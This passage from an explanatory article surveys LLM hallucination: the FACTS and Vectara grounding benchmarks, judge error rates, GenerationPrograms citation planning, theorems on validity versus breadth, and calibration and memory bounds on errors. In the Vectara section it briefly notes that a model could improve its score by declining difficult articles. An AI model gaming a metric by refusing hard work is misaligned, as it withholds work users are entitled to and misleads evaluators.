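| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 51.5% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% | 20.5% |

Models' accuracy from memory was a surprisingly weak predictor of their accuracy from supplied documents, with a correlation of about 0.33 across all 15 models. Gemini 3 Pro scored much higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory but about five points lower from documents. GPT-5 mini beat o3 by 22 points on documents despite scoring far lower from memory.

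The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists GPT-5.2 as the leader by March 2026, with 76.2 percent. Nearly a quarter of its answers failed, but this figure doesn't separate answers that contained unsupported statements from those that didn't do what the user asked. These results predate the newest models.

### Vectara's summarization leaderboard

Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from documents, uses a simpler task. Each model summarizes more than 7,700 articles, from news stories to an electronics manual, cutting each to at most a fifth of its length. The prompt forbids inference and outside knowledge, and gives the model a fixed sentence to return if it can't summarize the text.

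HHEM is a classifier trained to compare each summary with its article and score it from 0 to 1. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as hallucinated, and the hallucination rate is the share of such summaries. In *HHEM 2.1*, Vectara objects to using a general language model instead, because that model would be judging the work of a model much like itself.

Refusals don't count toward the hallucination rate, so a model could improve its rate by declining difficult articles. Vectara therefore also publishes the answer rate, the share of articles that the model summarized. Its chart of the best 25 models includes only those with an answer rate of at least 95 percent. Vectara publishes the average summary length as well.

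These extra columns matter in the August 2025 results below, which Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, preserved. The results come from the previous version of the leaderboard, which used about 1,000 articles.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Answer rate | Average length in words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finix-S1-32B | 0.6% | 99.8% | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7% | 100.0% | 65.2 |
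| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.8% | 99.7% | 61.5 |
| o3-mini-high | 0.8% | 100.0% | 79.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.1% | 89.5% | 73.2 |

The difference between 0.6 and 0.8 percent is about two summaries, which is too few to rank the models. But Finix produced about as many faulty summaries as Gemini 2.0 Pro even though its summaries were 41 percent longer.

Kimi K2's hallucination rate is hard to compare with the others because it declined to summarize about one article in ten. If it had summarized those too and hallucinated in 10 percent of those summaries, its overall rate would have been about 2.0 percent instead of 1.1 percent.

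Length is only a rough guide to content. Min and colleagues measured content directly by having people check 2024 models' summaries of 150 documents. On the English documents, 87.0 percent of Gemma 2's sentences were faithful, compared with 86.1 percent of GPT-4o's, but Gemma covered only 37.1 percent of the key facts and GPT-4o covered 50.0 percent. Ranked by error rate alone, Gemma would come out slightly ahead. Higher faithfulness didn't require lower coverage, however. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most faithful model tested (89.4 percent) and covered 52.7 percent of the key facts.

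Vectara replaced its old articles in November 2025 because the top models' scores had become too close to tell apart. The new articles include more technical material and are up to 32,000 tokens long. Hallucination rates rose sharply. In the launch results, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had a rate of 3.3 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6 percent.

### Whether reasoning helps

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Such models did badly on Vectara's new articles. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, gpt-oss-120B and DeepSeek-R1 all had hallucination rates above 10 percent, while the model with the lowest rate was small and inexpensive.

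The other results don't show a consistent disadvantage for reasoning models. The reasoning model o3-mini-high was near the top of Vectara's old leaderboard. On FACTS Grounding, o3 and o4-mini scored lower than GPT-4.1, which has no separate reasoning step, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored far higher than all three.

One possible explanation is that reasoning encourages a model to connect facts and draw conclusions, which Vectara's prompt forbids but many requests about a document require. The smaller models may also write simpler summaries with fewer claims that could be wrong. Comparing different models can't separate these explanations. A better test would run the same model with reasoning on and off, and compare summaries that cover the key facts equally well.

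### The judges' own mistakes

When error rates are low, the judge's mistakes can make up much of the score. If t is the true share of unfaithful summaries, d the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of faithful summaries that it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = t × d + (1 − t) × f

Suppose a judge catches 70 percent of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flags 3 percent of faithful ones. If 1 percent of a model's summaries are unfaithful, the judge will flag 3.7 percent, and about four in five of the flagged summaries will be faithful. If 5 percent of another model's summaries are unfaithful, the judge will flag 6.4 percent, so a fivefold difference between the models will measure as less than twofold.

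The judge's mistakes can also favor models that copy. If the judge wrongly flags only 1 percent of the faithful summaries from a model that copies heavily, a true error rate of 5 percent will be measured as 4.5 percent. A model that rewords more but has the same true rate would still be measured at 6.4 percent.

Vectara's researchers have acknowledged the limits of existing hallucination detectors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge, which they developed in response. It gives a language model examples of hallucinations that people have labelled, and it supports a separate leaderboard covering summaries, answers to questions and text written from data.

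Cheng and colleagues compared the FACTS suite's automated judge for questions about images with human annotators. The judge found 78 percent of the contradictions that people had marked, but only 63 percent of its flags were correct. Judging a text against a document is a different task, so these figures show only that such judges can make many mistakes.

Scores can also change when the judges change. A preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.8 percent on the original FACTS Grounding, according to LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects results. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2 percent on the second version, which has new judges. Google DeepMind also calls the second version "extended", so changes to the tasks may explain part of the drop.

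Min and colleagues found that language models were systematically biased when judging their own summaries. Human annotators also make mistakes. In an older collection, two experts found that annotators' labels had a balanced accuracy of 80 percent. Min and colleagues raised this to 93 percent by giving annotators short model-written arguments for and against each sentence.

### How much current models reword

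Neither benchmark reports how much the answers copy from their documents. The best recent evidence on rewording comes from *Not too long do read*, the December 2025 study of very short scientific summaries. The researchers collected 35,626 summaries from annotated bibliographies, in which scientists describe each cited paper in a sentence or so. They then gave five open-weight models the papers' abstracts and asked for summaries of the same length.

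The table shows the share of words and three-word sequences that don't occur in the abstract. The last column gives the estimated years of schooling a reader needs, based on word and sentence length.

| Written by | New words | New three-word sequences | Average length in words | Reading grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientists | 46.1% | 95.1% | 25 | 15.3 |
| Llama 4 | 39.9% | 92.7% | 43 | 18.1 |
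| gpt-oss | 39.2% | 92.7% | 62 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3 | 37.7% | 92.9% | 153 | 22.9 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.4% | 90.2% | 29 | 19.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 33.5% | 87.9% | 60 | 19.7 |

The models used fewer new words than the scientists. They mostly rearranged the abstract's vocabulary rather than copying whole sentences, and even for DeepSeek-R1, almost nine in ten three-word sequences were new.

The scientists' summaries had more new wording, but nobody checked whether the abstracts supported it, so the summaries weren't necessarily better. The scientists may have read the full papers, so some of their new words may carry information that the models never received. One paper used a method of locating genes to study milk production in dairy cattle, and the scientist wrote that the method works in "farm animals". That is useful to a reader of the bibliography, but a strict judge with only the abstract might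 call it unsupported. Other new words were standard phrasing, such as "this study shows".

The scientists' summaries were the shortest and, by all seven readability formulas the researchers used, the easiest to read. The models' summaries were harder to read than the abstracts. But some of the models ignored the requested length, and the researchers had switched off reasoning in three of them, so the results may not represent the best these models can do. The researchers also didn't test any of the leading commercial models.

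### Planning each sentence before writing it

If a model rewords a document, a reader needs some way to check the result. Wan, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *GenerationPrograms*, make a model decide where each sentence will come from before writing it. The program numbers the source sentences, and GPT-4o writes a plan made of four operations:

- Extraction copies a sentence.
- Paraphrasing puts a sentence into new words.
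- Compression shortens a sentence.
- Fusion combines two or more sentences.

For our ferry story, the plan might be

`fusion(S1, S2, instruction="Say how many people reached the shore")`

`compression(S3, instruction="Keep only the cancellation")`

GPT-4o then carries out each operation separately, using only the chosen sentences and the instruction. The result might be "Lifeboats took 212 passengers ashore after a ferry ran aground off Oban. Sailings are cancelled until Thursday." Because each operation uses a known set of sentences, the program can add the citations automatically.

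Wan and colleagues compared this with asking GPT-4o to write the answer and its citations in one step. They tested both methods on 948 factual questions (ASQA), 45 questions that call for long answers (LFQA), and summaries of groups of news articles. The scores combine two measures, whether the cited sentences fully support each statement and whether every citation is relevant. "Repaired" means the program checked each operation with an entailment model and tried again if the result wasn't supported.

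| Method | ASQA | LFQA | News summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step | 54.2 | 54.0 | 55.2 |
| One step, best of five answers | 77.9 | 69.3 | not reported |
| GenerationPrograms | 79.4 | 82.8 | 90.0 |
| GenerationPrograms, repaired | 83.4 | 85.5 | not reported |

These gains are in citation quality, which isn't the same as faithfulness. The one-step method left 16 percent of its ASQA sentences and 36 percent of its LFQA sentences without a citation. An uncited sentence may be faithful, but it counts against the method because the reader can't trace it. On ASQA, choosing the best of five ordinary answers nearly matched these gains. But repairing single operations is faster. On LFQA, it took 14.5 seconds per answer in total, compared with 30 seconds for writing and checking five answers.

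The answers seem to have lost little content. On LFQA, word overlap with the reference answers fell from 39.9 to 32.3, but a language model judge found almost no difference in correctness (87.5 and 86.7). Two people compared 25 pairs of answers with the references and rated the planned answers closer in meaning (4.3 to 3.8 out of 5). Both methods received the same automatic ratings for fluency and coherence, but the ratings were mediocre (1.3 out of 3 for fluency). Wan and colleagues didn't measure how much the answers copied.

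### Where errors can still enter

A sentence can be traced to its source and still be wrong. The table shows how often an entailment model found an operation's output supported by its input, and gives examples of possible errors in a story like ours.

| Operation | Supported, LFQA | Supported, ASQA | Possible error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrasing | 93.1% | 82.8% | "Ran aground" becomes "sank" |
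| Compression | 91.7% | 85.0% | "The operator fears the hull is cracked" becomes "The hull is cracked" |
| Fusion | 96.3% | 90.4% | The passengers and the hospital become "212 people went to hospital" |

Fusion had the highest rates of supported results, although it has the most opportunities to connect facts wrongly. The planner chose different sentences for each operation, so fusion may have received easier material. A plan can also apply one operation to the result of another. If errors are independent, paraphrasing a fused sentence on ASQA would give a supported result about 75 percent of the time (0.904 × 0.828).

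These errors can be subtle, as in an example that Wan and colleagues present as a success. One source sentence says that students who explore other cultures are more likely to show empathy and think critically. The next says that teachers can help students apply these skills to problems that require brainstorming. The fused sentence says that exploring cultures makes students more likely to "brainstorm viable solutions to problems", which neither source sentence says. The planner's instruction was to emphasize empathy and critical thinking, and instructions like this could lead a model to overstate what the source supports.

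Extraction avoids errors of wording, but the selected sentences can still mislead. If an early report says that everyone is safe and a later paragraph corrects it, a plan that uses only the early report will produce a false statement that is fully traceable to the source. Checking each operation against its input can't detect this error or the omission of important information.

A simpler method also treats selection and writing as separate steps. The model first copies out the relevant sentences, then writes a summary from them. Wan and colleagues tested this on the retrieved documents for ASQA and LFQA, using MiniCheck to score faithfulness.

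| Method | Faithfulness, ASQA | Faithfulness, LFQA | Average faithfulness | Average word overlap with reference answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying sentences | 92.0 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 28.1 |
| Copying, then writing | 94.5 | 95.1 | 94.8 | 30.1 |
| Writing directly | 92.5 | 89.6 | 91.1 | 32.3 |

On average, writing from copied sentences was as faithful as copying alone and recovered about half of the lost overlap with the reference answers. On LFQA, however, rewriting lowered faithfulness by 2.7 points, though it stayed well above that of direct writing. On ASQA, rewriting appeared to make the copied sentences more faithful, which is odd because sentences copied exactly should already score close to 100. Either GPT-4o altered some of them or MiniCheck marked down text copied straight from the source. Either way, differences of two or three points are too small to trust.

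Selecting sentences first helped less when Wan and colleagues combined it with GenerationPrograms. On LFQA, overlap with the reference answers rose from 32.3 to 37.9, but the citation score for individual sentences fell from 82.8 to 65.2. On ASQA, the citation score fell from 79.4 to 67.2, and the share of correct answers fell from 41.0 to 39.3 percent.

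## Mathematical limits on being both correct and broad

Many of the methods described so far reduced errors partly by copying more, saying less or declining to answer. Computer scientists have tried to determine mathematically whether some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. Their theorems treat a language as a set of strings and ignore sources, meaning and style. An output is valid if it belongs to the target language, and a generator has breadth if it eventually produces much of that language.

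### A guessing game with numbers

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe a game between an adversary and a generator. Both know a list of candidate languages L₁, L₂, L₃, …, each an infinite set of strings. The adversary secretly picks one as the target, K, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string in K eventually appears. After each string, the generator outputs a string that the adversary hasn't revealed, and nobody tells it whether the output was in K. The generator wins if, after some finite number of steps, all its outputs are in K.

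Suppose the strings are integers and the candidates are all the sequences with a fixed gap, some with a starting point and others running forever in both directions. If the adversary reveals 7 and 10, the generator can safely output 13, 16 and 19, because every candidate that contains 7 and 10 also contains those. It can win without identifying K, which might have a gap of 1 or 3 and might extend below 7. No method is certain to identify K. If the generator guesses that the sequence starts at −5, for example, the adversary can reveal −6.

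Mark Gold proved in 1967 that identifying K is impossible for many simple collections. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed, surprisingly, that a generator can succeed for every countable collection, meaning one whose members we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. This covers every language that a computer program can define, because we can list all possible programs.

Generating from the first candidate that fits the revealed strings can fail. If L₁ is all the positive integers and K is the even numbers, nothing the adversary reveals will rule out L₁, so the generator may output odd numbers forever.

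Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method prefers smaller sets. They call a candidate "critical" if it fits everything revealed so far and lies inside every earlier candidate that also fits. At step t, the generator does the following:

1. It finds the critical candidates among the first t on the list. These always nest inside one another.
2. It picks the last of them, which is the smallest.
3. It outputs that candidate's first unrevealed string.

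K eventually becomes critical and stays critical, because any earlier candidate that doesn't contain all of K is missing a string that the adversary will at some point reveal. Once K is critical, the generator picks either K or a critical candidate inside it, so its outputs are valid.

This caution can leave almost all of K unused. Let L₁ be the positive integers, and for n ≥ 2 let Lₙ be the numbers from 1 to n together with all the powers of 2. Suppose K is L₁ and the adversary reveals 1, 2, 3 and so on in order. After step 5, the smallest candidate that fits is L₅, so the generator outputs 8, the first member of L₅ not yet revealed. After step 9, the smallest candidate is L₉, and the generator outputs 16. The generator outputs only powers of 2, which make up 20 of the first million positive integers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan recognized this weakness and left open whether a better method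 could avoid it.

### Covering everything

Whether a generator can be both correct and broad depends on how breadth is defined. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) defines it using the generator's range, which is everything it could output after seeing a given set of examples. Full breadth requires the range to include every unseen string in the target language K, and validity requires it to include nothing else. In the paper's main setting, the examples are drawn at random from K rather than chosen by an adversary.

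They proved that no generator in a large class can be both correct and broad for any collection in which identifying K is impossible. The class consists of generators for which a program can decide whether a given string is a possible output, and it includes every model that writes one token at a time. In *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Charikar and Pabbaraju found a collection for which no generator of any kind can be both correct and broad.

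An example with powers of 2 shows why in the original game. The adversary reveals 1 to 10, then only powers of 2. The target could now be L₁₀, so a valid generator must eventually drop numbers such as 11 and 13 from its range. Once it has, the adversary reveals 11 to 20, then returns to powers of 2. If the adversary continues this pattern forever, it reveals every positive integer, so K is L₁, but the generator's range has been far too small infinitely many times.

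Allowing a few omissions doesn't help much. Kalavasis and colleagues proved a similar result for generators that may miss any finite number of strings, provided the generator's range eventually stops changing.

However, a generator can achieve both validity and full breadth for every countable collection if it also sees examples of invalid strings. In the powers-of-2 game, learning that 11 is invalid would immediately rule out L₁. Kalavasis and colleagues see this as support for training models with human feedback. A reliable check against a source would give similar information, because each sentence it rejects is an example of an invalid output.

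### Covering half

Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, set a less demanding goal. They put the strings of K in a fixed order and count how many of the first N the generator ever outputs:

share(N) = number of the first N strings that the generator outputs / N

The lower density (unrelated to the fragment density of summaries) is the lowest level that this share keeps approaching as N grows. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) explains that the order of the strings determines which ones count as early or important.

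No generator can guarantee a lower density above 1/2, even if it knows K from the start. The adversary can always reveal the first string in K that neither player has produced, and so take at least half of any initial stretch of K.

Kleinberg and Wei's first method guaranteed a lower density of 1/8 for every countable collection. Seven months later, *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) raised the guarantee to 1/2. By this measure, a generator that doesn't know K can do as well in the worst case as one that does.

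To achieve this, a generator has to return to larger candidates now and then without making errors forever. A simple rule for the powers of 2 is to output the smallest unused member of the smallest candidate that fits, except when the adversary reveals a number that rules that candidate out. The generator then outputs the smallest unused positive integer. If K is L₁₀, this can happen at most ten times, so the errors stop. If K is all the positive integers, it happens infinitely often, and the generator produces at least about a third of them. Kleinberg and Wei's more elaborate method reaches half and works for every countable collection.

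In another version of the problem, the adversary can withhold part of K forever, much as training data never contains every valid sentence. If the revealed strings have lower density α in K, the generator can guarantee that its output has lower density at least α/2. For example, if it sees 40 percent of K, it can produce at least 20 percent.

### Sparse holes

A generator can do well on every initial stretch and still miss large regions further along. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) illustrates this by taking the positive integers and removing the intervals from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + k. The table shows three of the gaps, with removals starting at k = 1.

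| k | Missing numbers | Size of gap | Share missing, from 1 to the end of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8 to 11 | 4 | 82% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1,034 | 11 | 6.3% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 to 1,048,596 | 21 | 0.02% |

The gaps keep growing, but the stretches between them grow much faster, so the missing share approaches zero and the lower density is 1. Lower Banach density instead takes the smallest share included over all long intervals, wherever they begin. It is 0 here because, for any length, some gap is at least that long.

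Position matters because language models represent texts as points in space, with similar texts close together. A large gap in that space could correspond to a topic or style that a model almost never produces, even if its output is broad overall.

Kleinberg and Wei proved that, for some countable collections, an adversary can hold every eventually valid generator to a lower Banach density of 0. In their proof, the adversary tries to reveal a whole stretch of K before the generator outputs any of it. The generator can interfere by outputting numbers further ahead. They constructed the collection so that, if the generator kept interfering forever, those outputs would be invalid for a candidate that still fits. An eventually valid generator must therefore stop interfering, and the adversary then completes the stretch and starts a longer one.

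Many collections don't have this problem. In the powers-of-2 example, L₁ is a limit of the smaller candidates, since any finite set of positive integers is consistent with infinitely many of them. More complicated collections have limits of limits, and so on. If there are finitely many of these levels, a generator can guarantee half of every long enough interval, so it can avoid holes in the powers-of-2 example.

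A follow-up paper, *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026), found the best possible guarantee for every target K when the strings lie along a line. It considers chains of ever smaller candidates inside K, which divide K into layers, each containing the strings in one candidate but not in the next smaller one. The adversary can take the first string of each layer, so the generator can count on only half of each layer, rounded down.

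For example, if an interval has ten strings in one layer, the generator can secure five of them, or 50 percent. If the layers have three, three and four strings, it can secure 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, or 40 percent. If there are ten layers of one string each, it can secure none. The best guarantee depends on the worst chains the adversary can force, and it can be any number from 0 to 1/2, depending on the collection. A single generator achieves the best guarantee for every target in a collection.

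In two or more dimensions, this may be impossible. The generator that does best on one target may have to do worse on another, so its designer must decide which targets matter more. Even when the generator is given K, the adversary can keep it almost entirely out of some large rectangles that contain very few strings for their area.

These theorems prove that holes are sometimes unavoidable, but not that they are common. Kleinberg and Wei designed the difficult collections to make holes unavoidable, and no one has shown that human languages resemble those collections.

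### Whether errors buy breadth

The results so far require errors to stop eventually, but in real models they don't. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) instead limits the hallucination rate, the long-run share of steps with an invalid output.

For countable collections, Kleinberg and Wei guarantee a lower density of 1/2 without errors. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore studied uncountable collections, which have too many members to put in a numbered list, even an infinite one. Most of those members cannot be defined by any program, so these results are further from practice.

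In one of their collections, the strings sit on an infinite branching tree, with one string at the first branching point, two at each point on the next level, three on the next, and so on. The target consists of all the strings along one path. Once the adversary reveals one string at a branching point, the generator can safely output the others there. The generator has to guess the next branch only after the adversary has revealed all the strings at that point, and the adversary can then take the other branch. No generator can succeed on this collection with only finitely many errors, but a generator needs to make at most 100 errors in the first 5,050 steps (2 percent) and 1,000 in the first 500,500 (0.2 percent), and its error rate approaches zero.

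Allowing more errors doesn't always increase breadth. Panigrahi and colleagues describe a collection for which a generator can eventually produce only valid output while covering a vanishing share of K. For this collection, no generator can guarantee more than a vanishing share, however many errors we allow. For any breadth from 0 to 1/2 and any error rate above zero, they also construct a collection that requires at least that error rate and permits no more than that breadth.

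The most extreme collection contains every infinite set of positive integers. The adversary always reveals the number one above the highest that either player has named. If the generator answers 50, the next number revealed is at least 51, so 50 is not in K. The generator therefore never gives a correct answer.

Errors may still be useful for breadth in general. Panigrahi and colleagues measure breadth from the start of an ordering, so their work leaves open whether occasional errors could fill the sparse holes in a countable collection.

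### Facts that appear only once

Two statistical arguments, neither involving an adversary, explain why models that answer from memory make errors. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider facts that follow no rule, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. They call a model calibrated if the probabilities it gives to such statements match how often the statements occur in real text. Training a model to predict text encourages calibration. Like naturalness in the proof about translation, calibration compares a system's output with the statistics of real text.

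Suppose 40 percent of new posts about lunch describe meals that appear nowhere in the training data. About 40 percent of a calibrated model's lunch reports must then also describe meals that aren't in the data. Nothing in the data shows which of those meals took place, and there are vastly more imaginary meals than real ones, so nearly all of these reports will be false.

To estimate the share of unfamiliar facts, Kalai and Vempala divide the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data by the number of documents, n. They call the result the monofact rate. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

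hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible false statements) − 7/√n

With a million documents, 400,000 facts that appear only once and a million false statements for every fact, a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates at least about 39 percent of the time (0.40 − 0.0003 − 0.007). If its miscalibration is 0.3, the bound falls to about 9 percent, and if it is 0.4 or more, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

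The bound can't be much higher, because Kalai and Vempala also describe a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the monofact rate. The bound also doesn't apply to all facts. It doesn't explain invented references, because most published articles appear in many reference lists. It doesn't explain arithmetic errors either, because arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn.

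The formula also assumes that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency in real text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without the equal-frequency assumption, the bound becomes useless when the training data is large compared with the number of unseen statements. In the example above, the 0.0003 term would become 300.

### Facts that don't fit in memory

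Kalai and Vempala place no limit on memory. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, instead consider a model that has seen every fact but can't store them all exactly. For each plausible statement, the model must give a confidence between 0 and 1 that the statement is a fact. The facts follow no pattern and are rare among plausible statements.

Storing n facts provably requires about n × KL bits, where KL measures how much the model's confidence scores for facts differ from its scores for false statements. If the model accepts every fact and a share ε of the false statements, the requirement becomes about n × log₂(1/ε) bits.

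Ten bits per fact is then enough to reduce ε to 1 in 1,024, and each further halving requires another bit per fact. With a million facts among a trillion plausible statements, a model with ten bits per fact would still accept nearly a billion false statements.

Guo and Li show that a model with too little memory achieves the lowest average logarithmic loss, the usual penalty in training, by recalling every fact and accepting some false statements with the same confidence. Forgetting some facts or being unsure about everything would give a higher loss. Assigning zero confidence to a fact would incur an infinite loss, while accepting a false statement incurs a finite one because the model's confidence stays below 1. They found the same tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on identification numbers, including those of real books.

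Because the accepted false statements have the same confidence as the facts, no confidence threshold can separate them. A system can use its memory differently and accept fewer false statements, but only by rejecting some facts. With ten bits per fact and the same trillion statements, Guo and Li's formula gives these results:

| Facts rejected | False statements accepted | Number accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
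| None | 1 in 1,024 | 977 million |
| 10% | 1 in 3,200 | 315 million |
| 50% | 1 in 4.2 million | 240,000 |

### When the premises fail

Both arguments idealize the training data, for instance by assuming that it contains no mistakes. Dropping that assumption wouldn't help a real model, but some of the other assumptions don't hold when a model has a source, can search, or can decline to answer.

| Argument | Premise | With a source | With search | When declining |
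| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration | The model can't tell whether an unseen statement is true | Fails | Fails if it finds evidence | Holds |
| Calibration | False statements far outnumber true ones | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Calibration | Unseen statements are equally likely to be true and equally frequent | Fails | Fails if it finds evidence | Can hold |
| Calibration | The model's probabilities match real text | Can fail | Can fail | Fails |
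| Memory | Facts follow no pattern and are rare | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Memory | The model must store the facts in limited memory | Fails | Fails if it finds the facts | Holds |
| Memory | The model minimizes average logarithmic loss | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail, but the memory limit remains |

Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must hallucinate when it is given a source, since a program that can check text against the source can discard the errors. So neither theorem explains why current models still make unsupported statements about documents they are given. Search similarly lets a model rely on an external record instead of its memory, provided that the search finds the right page and the model reports it correctly.

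Declining to answer affects the two arguments differently. A model that answers "I don't know" about unfamiliar lunches is no longer calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, so their bound doesn't prevent its error rate from falling to zero. They describe further training after pretraining as a way to trade calibration for fewer errors, although tests that reward guessing discourage this. But Guo and Li's model can't separate its wrong confident answers from its correct ones, so to avoid more errors it must also decline questions whose answers it has stored.
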